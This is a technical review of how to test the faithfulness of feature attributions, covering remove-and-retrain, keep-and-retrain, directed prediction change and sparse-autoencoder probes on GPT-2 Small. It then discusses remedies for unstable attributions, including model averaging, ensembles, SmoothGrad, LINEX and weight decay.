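Removing features can create inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph that is mostly grey. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if the missing features didn't matter. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image network correctly classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

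Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and compare the average accuracy with the result for randomly chosen pixels.

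A larger fall in accuracy is supposed to mean a better ranking. With 90% of pixels removed on ImageNet, accuracy was 63.5% for random removal, 66.8% for slopes and 68.2% for integrated gradients, so both methods did worse than random removal. Accuracy fell much further, to 11.1%, when pixels were ranked by the average of the squared slopes over noisy copies of the image, and to 10.4% when they were ranked by the variance of those slopes.

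ROAR doesn't measure faithfulness to the original classifier, because the retrained network may use different features. Hooker and colleagues' own experiment on artificial data illustrates this. They generated 16 features, only four of which contained the signal, with noise shared across the features. They then fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which they considered a false alarm, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began to remove the informative features.

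The original model did use those 12 features, however. They measure the shared noise, and a least-squares model gives them weights that help subtract it from the other four, as with the suppressor sensor in Haufe and colleagues' example, so removing them damages that model. The test without retraining correctly showed what the fitted model relied on, while ROAR showed which features contained information about the label.

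ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered attribution maps without using the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model, but it often improved the ROAR score. They traced this to a bias towards blurry maps, which they found on three image datasets and in a variant of ROAR. The bias probably arises because a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. The two methods that did best in Hooker and colleagues' tests also appeared to remove whole objects, so part of their advantage may come from the shape of their maps.

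### Negative attributions that reveal the label

Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the attributions before ranking them, which discards their signs, raised all three basic methods to slightly better than random. Cai and colleagues later found that this helps partly because ROAR removes the pixels with the highest signed attributions first, so pixels with large negative attributions stay in the image and can reveal its class.

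Suppose an image set has 100 trucks and 100 cars, and a mark appears on 50 of the trucks and 40 of the cars. The mark is weak evidence for "truck", and a classifier using it alone would get 110 of the 200 images right, or 55%. ROAR computes attributions for each image's own class, so the mark gets a positive attribution on trucks and a negative one on cars. If removal then deletes the mark from every truck but leaves it on the cars, only cars have it. A classifier that labels marked images as cars and the rest as trucks would now get 140 right, or 70%, so removing an important feature has made the classes easier to tell apart.

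The leak doesn't always happen. If only 10 cars had the mark, accuracy would fall from 70% to 55%. Cai and colleagues use an approximation to prove that the remaining feature becomes more informative about the class it counted against, provided it was already clearly informative about that class. Softmax adds to the problem because a feature that raises a class's logit can still have a negative attribution for that class's probability.

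Cai and colleagues show the leak with handwritten digits. In a picture of a 7, the pixels with negative attributions form a 1, and in a picture of a 9, they form a 4. When the researchers removed the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, the retrained network still classified 97.0% of digits correctly, compared with only 78.6% when the remaining 10% were chosen at random.

### Keeping features instead of removing them

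One remedy is to rank pixels for removal by the absolute value of their attributions. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest and retrain, so that high accuracy is evidence for the explanation. Hooker and colleagues had already tried this test and found that it distinguished poorly between attribution methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed and squared attributions, which made ROAR seem better at distinguishing methods than it was.

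The table gives accuracy, averaged over five runs, after each test removed 90% of the pixels. The original networks were 99.0% accurate on digits, 94.4% on the small photographs (CIFAR10) and 80.9% on the larger ones (STL10).

| Test | Images | Random | Slope | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain (lower is better) | digits | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
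| | small photographs | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| | larger photographs | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Keep and retrain (higher is better) | digits | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| | small photographs | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| | larger photographs | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Every method does worse than random in the remove-and-retrain test and better than random in the keep-and-retrain test. Integrated gradients ranks first on all three datasets when the test keeps the top pixels, although its lead over SmoothGrad on the small photographs is well within the variation between runs.

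The label can also leak when pixels are kept. In the example with trucks and cars, the mark would stay on 50 trucks and disappear from every car, so any image with the mark would be a truck. Accuracy would rise from 55% to 75%, and the gain would be credited to the explanation. The high scores for keeping pixels may therefore be partly due to the same leak that spoils ROAR. Explaining one fixed output for every image, such as the log-odds of truck against car, would prevent the leak in this example.

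Cai and colleagues also support their test by noting that it ranks integrated gradients first, as they expected from theory. This is weak support, because a test that can only confirm the expected order adds little to the theory.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so they also tried fine-tuning the original network on a sample of altered images. The version that needs the least compute updates only the final layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, it uses about a hundredth of the compute of full retraining. The fine-tuned network also stays closer to the one the attribution is meant to explain, since the hidden layers don't change.

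After final-layer fine-tuning on digits, accuracy was 96.5% with the top 10% of pixels from integrated gradients and 32.9% with a random 10%. When Cai and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels with the largest absolute attributions, accuracy fell to 11.4%. This second result is better evidence that integrated gradients found the pixels the network used, because ranking by absolute value discards the signs. On the small photographs, accuracy was 19.7% after the same removal and 19.1% after removing random pixels, so the test gave no such evidence there.

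They then used final-layer fine-tuning on two networks trained on ImageNet, again keeping the top 10% of pixels:

| Network | Random | Slope | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 18.1 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| SwinT, a transformer | 8.0 | 7.4 | 27.3 | 9.9 | 42.9 |

Integrated gradients performed barely better than random on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that much of the straight path from the baseline may cross flat regions, or that interactions between features may cancel along it. For example, with the output (x1 − x2)², an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns zero to both features, even though resetting either one alone to 0 changes the output by 1. The smoothed version avoids some of this cancellation by adding noise to points on the path. These explanations are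 plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

### A repeatable test for slopes

Resetting features to a baseline tests contributions better than slopes. In the introduction's example, where the logit is 2a − b, the slope in a is +2, but resetting a from 1 to its baseline of 3 raises the logit by 4. A feature with a positive attribution passes a deletion test only if removing it lowers the logit, so this slope fails even though it is correct.

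*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in real data, using credit records with 20 features and a large set of skin-lesion images. In the paper's linear classifiers, where slopes describe the model exactly, the ordinary removal test scored slopes only slightly better than random attributions.

Their alternative multiplies each change in output by two signs:

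sign(φᵢ) × sign(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (output after the reset − output before it).

In the example, the product is (+1) × (−1) × (+4) = −4, which counts as a fall and so supports the slope. The published formula uses the sign of the feature's new value instead of sign(xᵢ − xᵢ′). With the zero baseline used in the experiments, that sign would always be zero, so Iselborn and colleagues presumably mean the direction of the change. The test removes features once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, then scores the gap between the two curves, giving early steps more weight.

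The test uses no random sampling, so repeating it gives the same score. It needed 40 runs of the classifier per image, compared with 640 for a reliable estimate of infidelity, and was about eight times faster on average. It also ranked slopes well ahead of the other methods for the linear classifiers.

The evidence that the directed score measures the same property as infidelity is mixed. Better attributions should have lower infidelity and higher directed scores, so the rank correlation between the two should be negative. Across the methods other than LIME, the correlation was between −0.42 and −0.71 for the four classifiers. Across hundreds of LIME settings, it was −0.83 for the linear credit model but +0.70 for the credit network. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the positive correlation to infidelity scores that barely differed and to a few settings in which LIME's coefficients were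 nearly zero. They consider both to be weaknesses of infidelity as a measure.

Even the directed score can give a bad result for exact slopes. In the three-feature example, x1 has the largest weight, but resetting it changes the logit by only 0.2, while resetting x3, which has the smallest weight, changes it by 1.5. The curve that starts with the largest weight therefore falls more slowly at first, and the correct weights get a negative score. The two signs correct for the direction of each reset but not for its size. On images, each step also resets many pixels at once, and the directions of those resets may conflict. For slopes, infidelity with small random changes is still the more accurate test, if the analyst can draw enough samples.

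### Correlated features

Suppose two features, a and b, are always equal, and the classifier's logit is a. An explanation that attributes the logit entirely to b is wrong, but several of these tests can't detect the mistake.

Removal without retraining gives the right answer, because resetting a changes the logit and resetting b doesn't. But resetting only one of them creates inputs in which a and b differ, and such inputs never occur in the data. Two neural networks that agree on every real case can respond differently to these inputs and so get different test results.

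When either a or b is removed, retraining lets the new model use the other. Removing either one therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, so both look unimportant. Keeping either one preserves full accuracy, so the wrong explanation scores as well as the right one. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing different shares of the features and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy, which would show that the last of a redundant group has been removed. This can reveal that the group matters, but not which member the original classifier used. Cai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning only the final layer reduces the problem, because the hidden layers can't learn to use a feature they had ignored. This doesn't help with a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers.

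More realistic replacements can leave the input unchanged. If the test replaces a with the value that b predicts, it restores the original value, and the output doesn't change. Infidelity has a similar limit. If its random changes keep a and b equal, the predicted change depends only on the sum of their attributions, so every way of dividing the same total between them gets the same score.

An analyst can test the joint attribution of a group of correlated features on fairly realistic inputs by changing the features together, as Nair and colleagues recommend. Testing how the explanation divides credit within the group requires changing some of the features without the others, which breaks the correlation found in the data, so the analyst should report how far the test inputs were from any real case.

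## A linear and a neural classifier compared on language-model features

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the internal activations of the language model GPT-2 Small. They then changed those activations and checked whether each classifier's attributions matched the effects on the language model. They averaged signed contributions over many sentences and measured effects in GPT-2 Small rather than in the classifiers that the attributions explain, and both choices affect the results.

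### The features and the two probes

As GPT-2 Small processes a text, each of its 12 layers produces a list of 768 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers rarely have a clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set:

activations ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant.

The directions v are the same for every text. The multiplier f is the feature's value for this token, and it is never negative. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large multipliers, so most features are zero for any one token. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders like this for a smaller language model. Crowdworkers found the features significantly easier to interpret than single neurons.

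Xie and Al-Moubayed used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 7 and took the feature values at the last token of each sentence. They trained the probes on 47,144 sentences and kept 10,103 others for testing the attributions.

The logistic regression takes all 32,768 features, and its lasso penalty leaves about 1,400 nonzero weights. The neural network has one hidden layer of 32 units and takes only 116 features, all with nonzero weights in the logistic regression and active in at least 5% of validation sentences. The logistic regression was 76.1% accurate and the network 73.5%. Because the two classifiers differ in both inputs and architecture, a difference between their attributions may not come from the network's nonlinearity. A logistic regression trained on the same 116 features would have separated the two causes.

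### Measuring importance and direction

For each probe, Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated SHAP values, integrated gradients and gradient times input difference on the logit. They averaged the signed results over 2,000 test sentences to give each feature one score per method. They also scored features by their weights in the logistic regression and, for the network, by the unsigned overall size of their weights into the hidden layer.

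To measure a feature's effect, they intervened on GPT-2 Small itself:

1. Run a sentence up to layer 7 and convert the activations into autoencoder features.
2. Change one feature. Ablation sets it to zero, and steering adds a chosen amount to it.
3. Convert the features back into activations and run the remaining layers.
4. Take the logit of "wonderful" as the next word minus the logit of "awful".
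5. Subtract the same quantity from a run that converts the activations back and forth without changing any feature, so that the autoencoder's own errors don't count as an effect.

They defined two kinds of faithfulness:

- Importance faithfulness is the rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the absolute effects.
- Directional faithfulness is the rank correlation between the signed attributions and the signed effects. For ablation, the effects first change sign, because removing a feature that favours "wonderful" should lower the result.

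This version of directional faithfulness compares the order of signed values, so a high score doesn't guarantee matching signs. If three features have attributions of 3, 2 and 1 and effects of 1, −1 and −2, the rank correlation is 1 even though two of the three signs are wrong.

The main test steered each of the 116 features at the last token only:

| Probe | Attribution | Importance | Direction |
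|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input difference | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Neural network | Size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | no sign |
| | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| | Gradient times input difference | 0.197 | −0.031 |

An asterisk marks results that remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, which is meant to keep false positives below 5% of the significant results. Xie and Al-Moubayed count four of the eight logistic regression tests as significant after this correction, but three of the methods give identical results on a linear classifier, so only two of the four distinct results are significant.

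The logistic regression's weights did well on direction and badly on importance, while its averaged SHAP values did the opposite. Xie and Al-Moubayed sensibly conclude that direction and importance need separate tests, but the choice of scores explains much of the pattern.

Adding an amount to a feature tests the classifier's slope for that feature, and the logistic regression's weights are its slopes. The closest equivalent for the neural network is its signed slope averaged over sentences, which the comparison left out. The network's signed scores were all averaged contributions, which also failed to predict the direction of the effect for the logistic regression. The table therefore isn't evidence that attributions predict direction less well for the network than for the logistic regression.

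### What averaging does to the sign

For the logistic regression, a feature's average contribution is its weight times the difference between its mean over the inputs and its mean over the baselines. That difference is due to chance, so the contribution's sign is close to random. SHAP values for the neural network have the same problem, because swapping an input with its baseline reverses the sign of every SHAP value. For example, with the logit a + b − 3ab, a contributes −0.5 when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), and +0.5 when the two are swapped. If inputs and baselines are random samples from the same population, each pair is equally likely in either order, so the expected average SHAP value is zero for any classifier.

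Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both from random parts of the same dataset. We would expect directional scores near zero, such as −0.054 and −0.157, even if the SHAP value for every sentence were exactly right.

For the neural network, integrated gradients and gradient times input difference used one mean baseline, so their average attributions need not be zero. But these averages can reflect the curvature of the output instead of whether raising a feature raises or lowers it. For example, if the output is x² and the baseline is 0, the average attribution is positive even if raising x lowers the output for half the inputs.

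Feature scale may explain part of the importance scores. Features whose values vary more have larger chance differences between sample means, which makes their averaged contributions larger. The steering also pushed features further if their usual active values were larger. A feature with large values could therefore have both a large averaged attribution and a large measured effect, whatever its weight. The plain weight doesn't include feature scale, which may be why it scored only 0.096 on importance. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared scaled pushes with equal ones, but only on 20 features, and neither gave a clear correlation.

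### Attributions for single sentences

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared averaged SHAP values with those calculated for each sentence. For each of 100 sentences, they combined the 20 features with the largest SHAP values in that sentence and the 20 with the largest averaged values. They ablated these features one at a time and calculated the correlations within the sentence. The table gives the mean correlations.

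| Features | Probe | Importance, sentence's own SHAP | Importance, averaged SHAP | Direction, sentence's own SHAP | Direction, averaged SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | Logistic regression | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| | Neural network | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Active in the sentence | Logistic regression | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| | Neural network | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

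Across all candidate features, the sentence's own SHAP values did better than averaged values on both importance and direction. But many candidates were already zero in the sentence, so ablating them had no effect, and only the sentence's own values can reflect which features are active. Among active features, the advantage on importance disappeared for the logistic regression and reversed for the network, but the advantage on direction remained.

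Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, and the swap argument above supports this conclusion. The size of the advantage from using each sentence's own values is less certain. Those values scored only 0.144 and 0.094, so most of the advantage comes from the averaged values scoring well below zero.

Those negative scores may be due to chance in the single background sample. If the leading features happened to have higher values in the background than in the test sentences, their averaged contributions would have the opposite sign to their weights. This would affect both probes, since they used the same rows. The p-values for the advantage on direction are below 10⁻¹⁵, but they were calculated as if the 100 sentences were independent, even though each probe has one set of averaged values for all of them. Repeating the calculation with several backgrounds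 would show how much of the advantage remains.

In the logistic regression, a feature's weight would probably have the same sign as its attributions for individual sentences, because an active feature is nearly always above its mean.

### Inserted and deleted words

Nobody knows which features should matter in ordinary reviews, so a low correlation could mean bad attributions or an insensitive test. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore made pairs of sentences with a known change in sentiment. They either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to the end of a neutral sentence.

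They then tested whether the attributions identified the features whose values had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Edit | GPT-2's output moved the expected way | Sentence's own SHAP | Averaged SHAP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word deleted | 77% | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
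| Clause added | 70% | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. They conclude that attributions detect the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

The position of the edit could also explain the gap. The added clause comes at the end of the sentence, where the probes take their features, but the deleted word can be anywhere. The gap could also arise because deleting a word can switch off the features that responded to it. In a linear probe, such a feature contributes only −w times its mean to the edited sentence's score, which is tiny if the feature is rarely active. Explaining the original sentence, which still contains the word, would be a fairer test of whether an attribution can find the word's influence.

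The score of 0.792 also doesn't show that the attributions found the sentiment in a particular sentence. Averaged SHAP, which ranks the features the same way for every sentence, scored exactly as well as SHAP values calculated for each sentence. This could happen if clauses of the form "it was …" change much the same features each time.

GPT-2's output moved in the wrong direction for 23% of deletions and 30% of additions. The difference between "wonderful" and "awful" is therefore a noisy measure of sentiment, which limits how well any attribution can score on tests that use it.

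### Explaining the probe or the language model

The attributions explain the probe's logit, while the effects come from GPT-2's later layers. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because people usually study such features to understand the language model. But an attribution can be exactly right about the probe and still not match the effect on GPT-2's output. Suppose features a and b are always equal, the probe uses only a, and GPT-2's later layers use only b. The probe's attribution for a is correct, but changing a has no effect on GPT-2's output.

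For a small push of size α, the effect of steering feature i is approximately

α(vᵢ · g),

where vᵢ is the feature's direction and g is the gradient of GPT-2's logit difference with respect to the layer's activations. The probe's weights don't appear in this formula.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared how well a language model's gradient and a linear probe predict the effects of ablating features. They tested four language models on tasks such as naming a country's capital. The probe regressed the model's output on the activations along one feature's direction at the last token. For GPT-2, the gradient predicted the correct sign for 92% of ablations that had any effect, and the probe for 21%. The probe scored below chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and a probe limited to the last token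 predicts zero for a feature active only earlier in the text.

They also proved that a record of natural activations and outputs can't generally determine even the sign of an intervention's effect. An intervention can push the activations in a direction along which the recorded data never vary, and two models with identical outputs on all the data can have their outputs change in opposite ways under that push. The gradient provides the missing information, at least for small pushes.

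Marks and colleagues had already used gradient methods successfully to measure how autoencoder features affect the language model's own output. They estimated the effect of replacing a feature's value by multiplying the change in value by the gradient. The estimates were accurate except in some of the earliest parts of the network, where they were too small and integrated gradients did better. This suggests that the poor directional scores in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study are not a general failure of gradient methods on such features.

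A feature can also help a probe but have little influence on the language model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) studied features in two Gemma 2 models. Features in early layers mostly responded to particular input words, and features in late layers mostly promoted particular output words. Features in the middle layers scored low on both. Layer 7 of GPT-2 Small is just past the middle, so its features may include many that are useful to a probe but have little direct effect on the next word.

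The sign of a feature's effect can change from sentence to sentence. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) found that pushing activations along a direction associated with a concept promoted the concept in some contexts and suppressed it in others. A single weight per feature can't represent both effects. They also trained linear probes restricted to directions to which the later layers were sensitive, which improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy at detecting concepts by only 3%.

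To test whether an attribution is faithful to the probe, an analyst should change the feature and rerun the probe. For questions about GPT-2, the analyst should compute the attribution on GPT-2's own logit difference. A study that does both can measure how much of a mismatch comes from the attribution method and how much from differences between the probe and GPT-2.

### Small samples and one setting

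Xie and Al-Moubayed tested one small language model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. They repeated the steering test with ten random draws of 20 features, this time applying the push at every token. None of the 150 resulting correlations remained significant after correction when they pooled all the draws for each probe, which they take as a sign that the results depend on which features they sampled.

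However, the draws were too small to be a strong test. With 20 features, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level even without correction, so a true correlation of 0.41 would fail more than half the time. For the logistic regression's weights, directional faithfulness averaged 0.320 over the ten draws, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.203 to 0.433. This is the best-supported positive result in the study, but all ten draws used the same 116 features and the same probe, so they don't show whether it would hold for a retrained probe.

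### Linear and multi-layer probes on images

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) compared linear and multi-layer probes on image networks. They kept each network fixed, trained probes on its final features and traced the probes' attributions back to the pixels. To score an explanation, they placed images of different classes in a grid, computed attributions for one class and calculated the share of positive attribution that fell on that class's image.

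The loss used to train a linear probe strongly affected its score. Adding the same shift to every class logit doesn't change the standard cross-entropy loss, so training doesn't fix that shift. Two linear probes that differed only by such a shift made identical predictions but scored 65.7% and 11.9%. Binary cross-entropy, which trains a separate yes-or-no output for each class, does fix the shift. With an attribution method that passes scores backwards through the network, switching to binary cross-entropy raised the probe's score from 52% to 92% for DINO, a network trained without labels, and from 19% to 51% for CLIP, a network trained on images and captions.

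Extra layers helped when they were B-cos layers, which shrink an output unless the layer's weights point in nearly the same direction as its input. The table gives results for three networks trained without labels, using integrated gradients:

| Network | Accuracy, linear probe | Accuracy, three-layer B-cos probe | Grid score, linear probe | Grid score, three-layer B-cos probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
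| MoCov2 | 66.9% | 71.3% | 69% | 83% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83% | 85% |
| DINO | 70.6% | 73.1% | 70% | 89% |

Adding conventional layers consistently lowered the grid score on the same dataset, although a related score rose on another dataset. So adding layers to a probe can make its explanations better or worse, depending on the type of layer.

The grid score measures whether positive attributions fall on the right object, not whether they are faithful. The two equivalent linear probes had different logits, so each explanation could be exactly faithful to its own probe even though one scored more than five times as high as the other.

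## Making attributions steadier and what it costs

Developers can make an attribution more stable by changing the explanation, the training or the model itself. Changing only the explanation leaves the predictions the same, but the explanation may no longer match the model that makes them. Changing the training or the model avoids this mismatch, but usually lowers accuracy or requires more computation.

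| Remedy | What it changes | What it steadies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging attributions over retrained models | the explanation | rankings or signs across seeds | may not match the deployed model |
| Deploying an ensemble | the model | predictions and attributions across seeds | many models to train and run |
| Smoothing over nearby inputs | the explanation | slopes across similar inputs | can hide real local changes |
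| Weight decay and smoother activations | the training | slopes across retraining | can flatten real effects |
| Monotone constraints | the model | signs across inputs and retraining | a false sign if the constraint is wrong |
| Additive models | the model | each feature's effect as other features vary | no interactions |

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy for unstable rankings called DASH. In its simplest form it works as follows:

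1. Train about 25 models that differ only in their random seed.
2. For each model, calculate every feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the test set.
3. Average these importances over the models.
4. Report a tie for any two features whose average gap in importance is less than 1.96 standard errors.

The ties are unavoidable, because no stable ranking can order two interchangeable features and still be faithful to every retrained model.

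On simulated data with groups of correlated features, DASH cut the share of reversed pairs from 16–19% for a single model to 3–4%. Resampling the SHAP calculation for one model made no difference, because the instability came from retraining. Another method did not rank features whose confidence intervals overlapped. It reversed 0.2–3.1% of the pairs it ranked, but it ranked only about 22 of 40.

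Twenty-five models are too few for close pairs. In the breast tumour data, the two most unstable measures of tumour size changed places 45% of the time with single models and still did so 30% of the time with averages of 25. With averages of 50 they never did, but the experiment had only 50 models to draw on, so every average of 50 probably used the same ones. For a 5% chance of getting a pair in the wrong order, Caraker and colleagues give the number of models as

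2.71 × σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the true gap in importance and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. For this pair, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives about 120 models.

DASH can't make signs more stable, because it discards them in its second step. An analyst can instead average the signed SHAP values for one input across retrained models. The same formula applies, with Δ as the average attribution. Suppose a feature's attribution averages +0.1 across these models, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the attributions are normally distributed, a single model gives a negative value 37% of the time, and averaging over 25 models reduces this to about 5%.

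To save computation, Caraker and colleagues suggest training five models first and adding more only if some pairs look unstable. They estimate that this takes about 12 models on average. The decision to stop at five depends on a quick screen that compares how often the trees split on each feature. On the breast tumour data, that screen caught only 27% of the unstable pairs, so an analyst who stops because it found none may well have missed some.

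### Explaining the model that makes the decision

An average over retrained models may describe none of them. Take the classifiers 2a − b and −a + 2b from the introduction, which give the same outputs because a and b are always equal. Averaging their weights gives +0.5 for each feature. If the lender has deployed 2a − b, the average has the wrong sign for b. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues therefore advise reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. A refusal letter should leave out the average because it has to describe the model that refused the applicant.

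The lender could instead deploy the ensemble. If the ensemble averages the two models' logits, the deployed model is 0.5a + 0.5b. SHAP values are linear in the model, so averaging the two models' signed SHAP values, computed with the same background, gives exactly the ensemble's SHAP values. The objection then no longer applies, as long as the SHAP values are computed for the logits, since those are what the ensemble averages.

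DASH's own importances still don't describe this ensemble, because they average absolute values. In the example, they correspond to a weight of 1.5 for each feature, three times the ensemble's actual weight of 0.5. A lender that deploys the ensemble should average the signed values before taking absolute values.

Black and colleagues designed selective ensembles, which can abstain from predicting. Each model votes for a class, and the ensemble returns the winning class only if a statistical test rejects a tie at the 5% level. With ten models, at least nine must agree. With five, even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625, so the ensemble always abstains.

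At least two of the 24 single networks disagreed on the label for 57% of test inputs on German Credit and 4% to 10% on the other six datasets. No two selective ensembles of ten models gave an input opposite labels, though one could label an input on which another abstained. They abstained on 29% of German Credit inputs and on 3% to 6% elsewhere. Doubling the ensemble to 20 models reduced these figures to 17% and 1% to 4%. A lender would have to send applicants to a human reviewer whenever the ensemble abstained, so the method requires the most human review where the networks disagree most, which is also where it is most needed.

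The statistical guarantee covers labels, not attributions. Black and colleagues averaged the members' slopes and found that two ensembles' explanations agreed more as the ensembles grew. But a majority vote has a slope of zero almost everywhere, because a small change in the input rarely changes any vote, so the averaged slopes describe the members' scores rather than the majority vote. A developer who wants the explanation to match the decision exactly can average the scores and apply the threshold to that average.

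Ordinary voting ensembles were about as accurate as single networks in these tests, so their main drawback is the extra computation. An ensemble of 25 networks takes 25 times as long to train and run, which is trivial for small models of tabular data but often impractical for a large network.

### Smoothing over nearby inputs

SmoothGrad averages a classifier's slopes over noisy copies of an input. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) point out in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that this average is the slope of a different classifier, whose output at each input is the original's average output over noisy copies of that input. SmoothGrad is faithful to this smoothed classifier, which may or may not be close to the deployed one.

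Suppose the logit is x + 0.1 sin(50x), a rising line with small, fast ripples. Its slope is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which ranges from −4 to +6 and is negative for 44% of inputs. Averaging the slope over noise added to x, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gives almost exactly 1. This smoothed slope is better for predicting the effect of a large change, because any increase in x of more than 0.2 raises the logit. For an increase of 0.01, it often has the wrong sign.

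SmoothGrad doesn't prevent the sign change in the logit a + b − 3ab. The slope in a is 1 − 3b, and averaging it over symmetric noise in b leaves it unchanged, so its sign still changes between b = 0.32 and b = 0.35. SmoothGrad averages out local fluctuations in the slope, but it can't remove a steady change like this one. Widening the noise makes slopes steadier but less local, a trade-off that Sarpong and Commey also describe.

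*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) introduces LINEX, a more cautious method that drops a feature when its direction is in doubt. LINEX samples points around the input, as LIME does, then draws two resamples from them and fits a linear model to each. The explanation is the sum of the two models. LINEX refits the models in turn, each time choosing the coefficients that make the sum best fit that model's own resample, and it caps the size of every coefficient.

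The cap removes unstable features. Suppose it is 1, and a feature's coefficient would be 0.8 using one resample alone and 0.3 using the other. The first model keeps raising its coefficient to bring the sum up to 0.8 until it reaches the cap at +1. The second then settles at −0.7, which makes the sum 0.3. If the second resample alone would give −0.3 instead, its model would need a coefficient of −1.3 but can only reach −1, so the sum is 0. Dhurandhar and colleagues proved the general rule that, for independent features and a loose enough limit on the total size of the coefficients, LINEX returns the coefficient with the smaller magnitude if the signs agree and zero if they don't.

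They measured the result with a rescaled form of sign consistency, which is 0 when signs split evenly and 1 when they all agree. On iris flower data, it rose from 0.65 with LIME to 0.80 with LINEX. If no attributions are zero, that means sign consistency rose from 82% to 90%. On medical spending data, LIME already scored 0.98 and LINEX didn't improve on it.

How much fidelity LINEX lost depended on how it chose its neighbouring points. With random noise, it matched the classifier's output about as well as LIME did. With more realistic neighbours, its average error was 0.100 on pictures of clothes and 0.053 on film reviews, compared with 0.001 and 0.029 for a version of LIME that used the same kind of neighbours.

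LINEX may also be removing something other than what its designers intended. In the experiments, both resamples came from the same set of points, so their linear models estimate the same coefficients. When the signs differ, the likely reason is sampling error around a coefficient close to zero, and drawing more points would make the disagreement disappear even if the slope really reverses nearby. Fitting separate models to different parts of the neighbourhood, such as low and high values of b, would be a better way to find real reversals. Reporting a reversal as zero is also misleading, because readers will take it to mean that the feature has no effect. "The direction depends on b" would be more accurate.

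Dhurandhar and colleagues also applied LINEX to a financial institution's fraud detector. Experts there thought the attributions made sense, particularly their signs, for 913 of 1,000 invoices. This shows that the explanations were plausible, but not that they were faithful. If the detector had learned a relationship backwards, which is the kind of error the experts would want to find, a faithful explanation would have looked wrong to them.

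### Changing how the network trains

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, looked for training choices that keep slopes steady when a developer retrains a network on slightly different data. For simple networks, they proved upper bounds on how much the slopes change. The bounds shrink with stronger weight decay (the ridge penalty applied to a network) and with lower curvature, meaning that slopes change more gradually from one input to the next. Developers can lower the curvature by replacing the ReLU activation function, which bends sharply at zero, with softplus, a rounded version.

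In one test, Meyer and colleagues trained networks on data from before 2012 to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the world median, then retrained them from scratch on the full dataset. The average change in the slopes was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a decay of 0.001 and 0.003 with a decay of 0.01. At a decay of 0.001, switching to the smoothest softplus they tried halved the change to 0.076. Accuracy was similar throughout.

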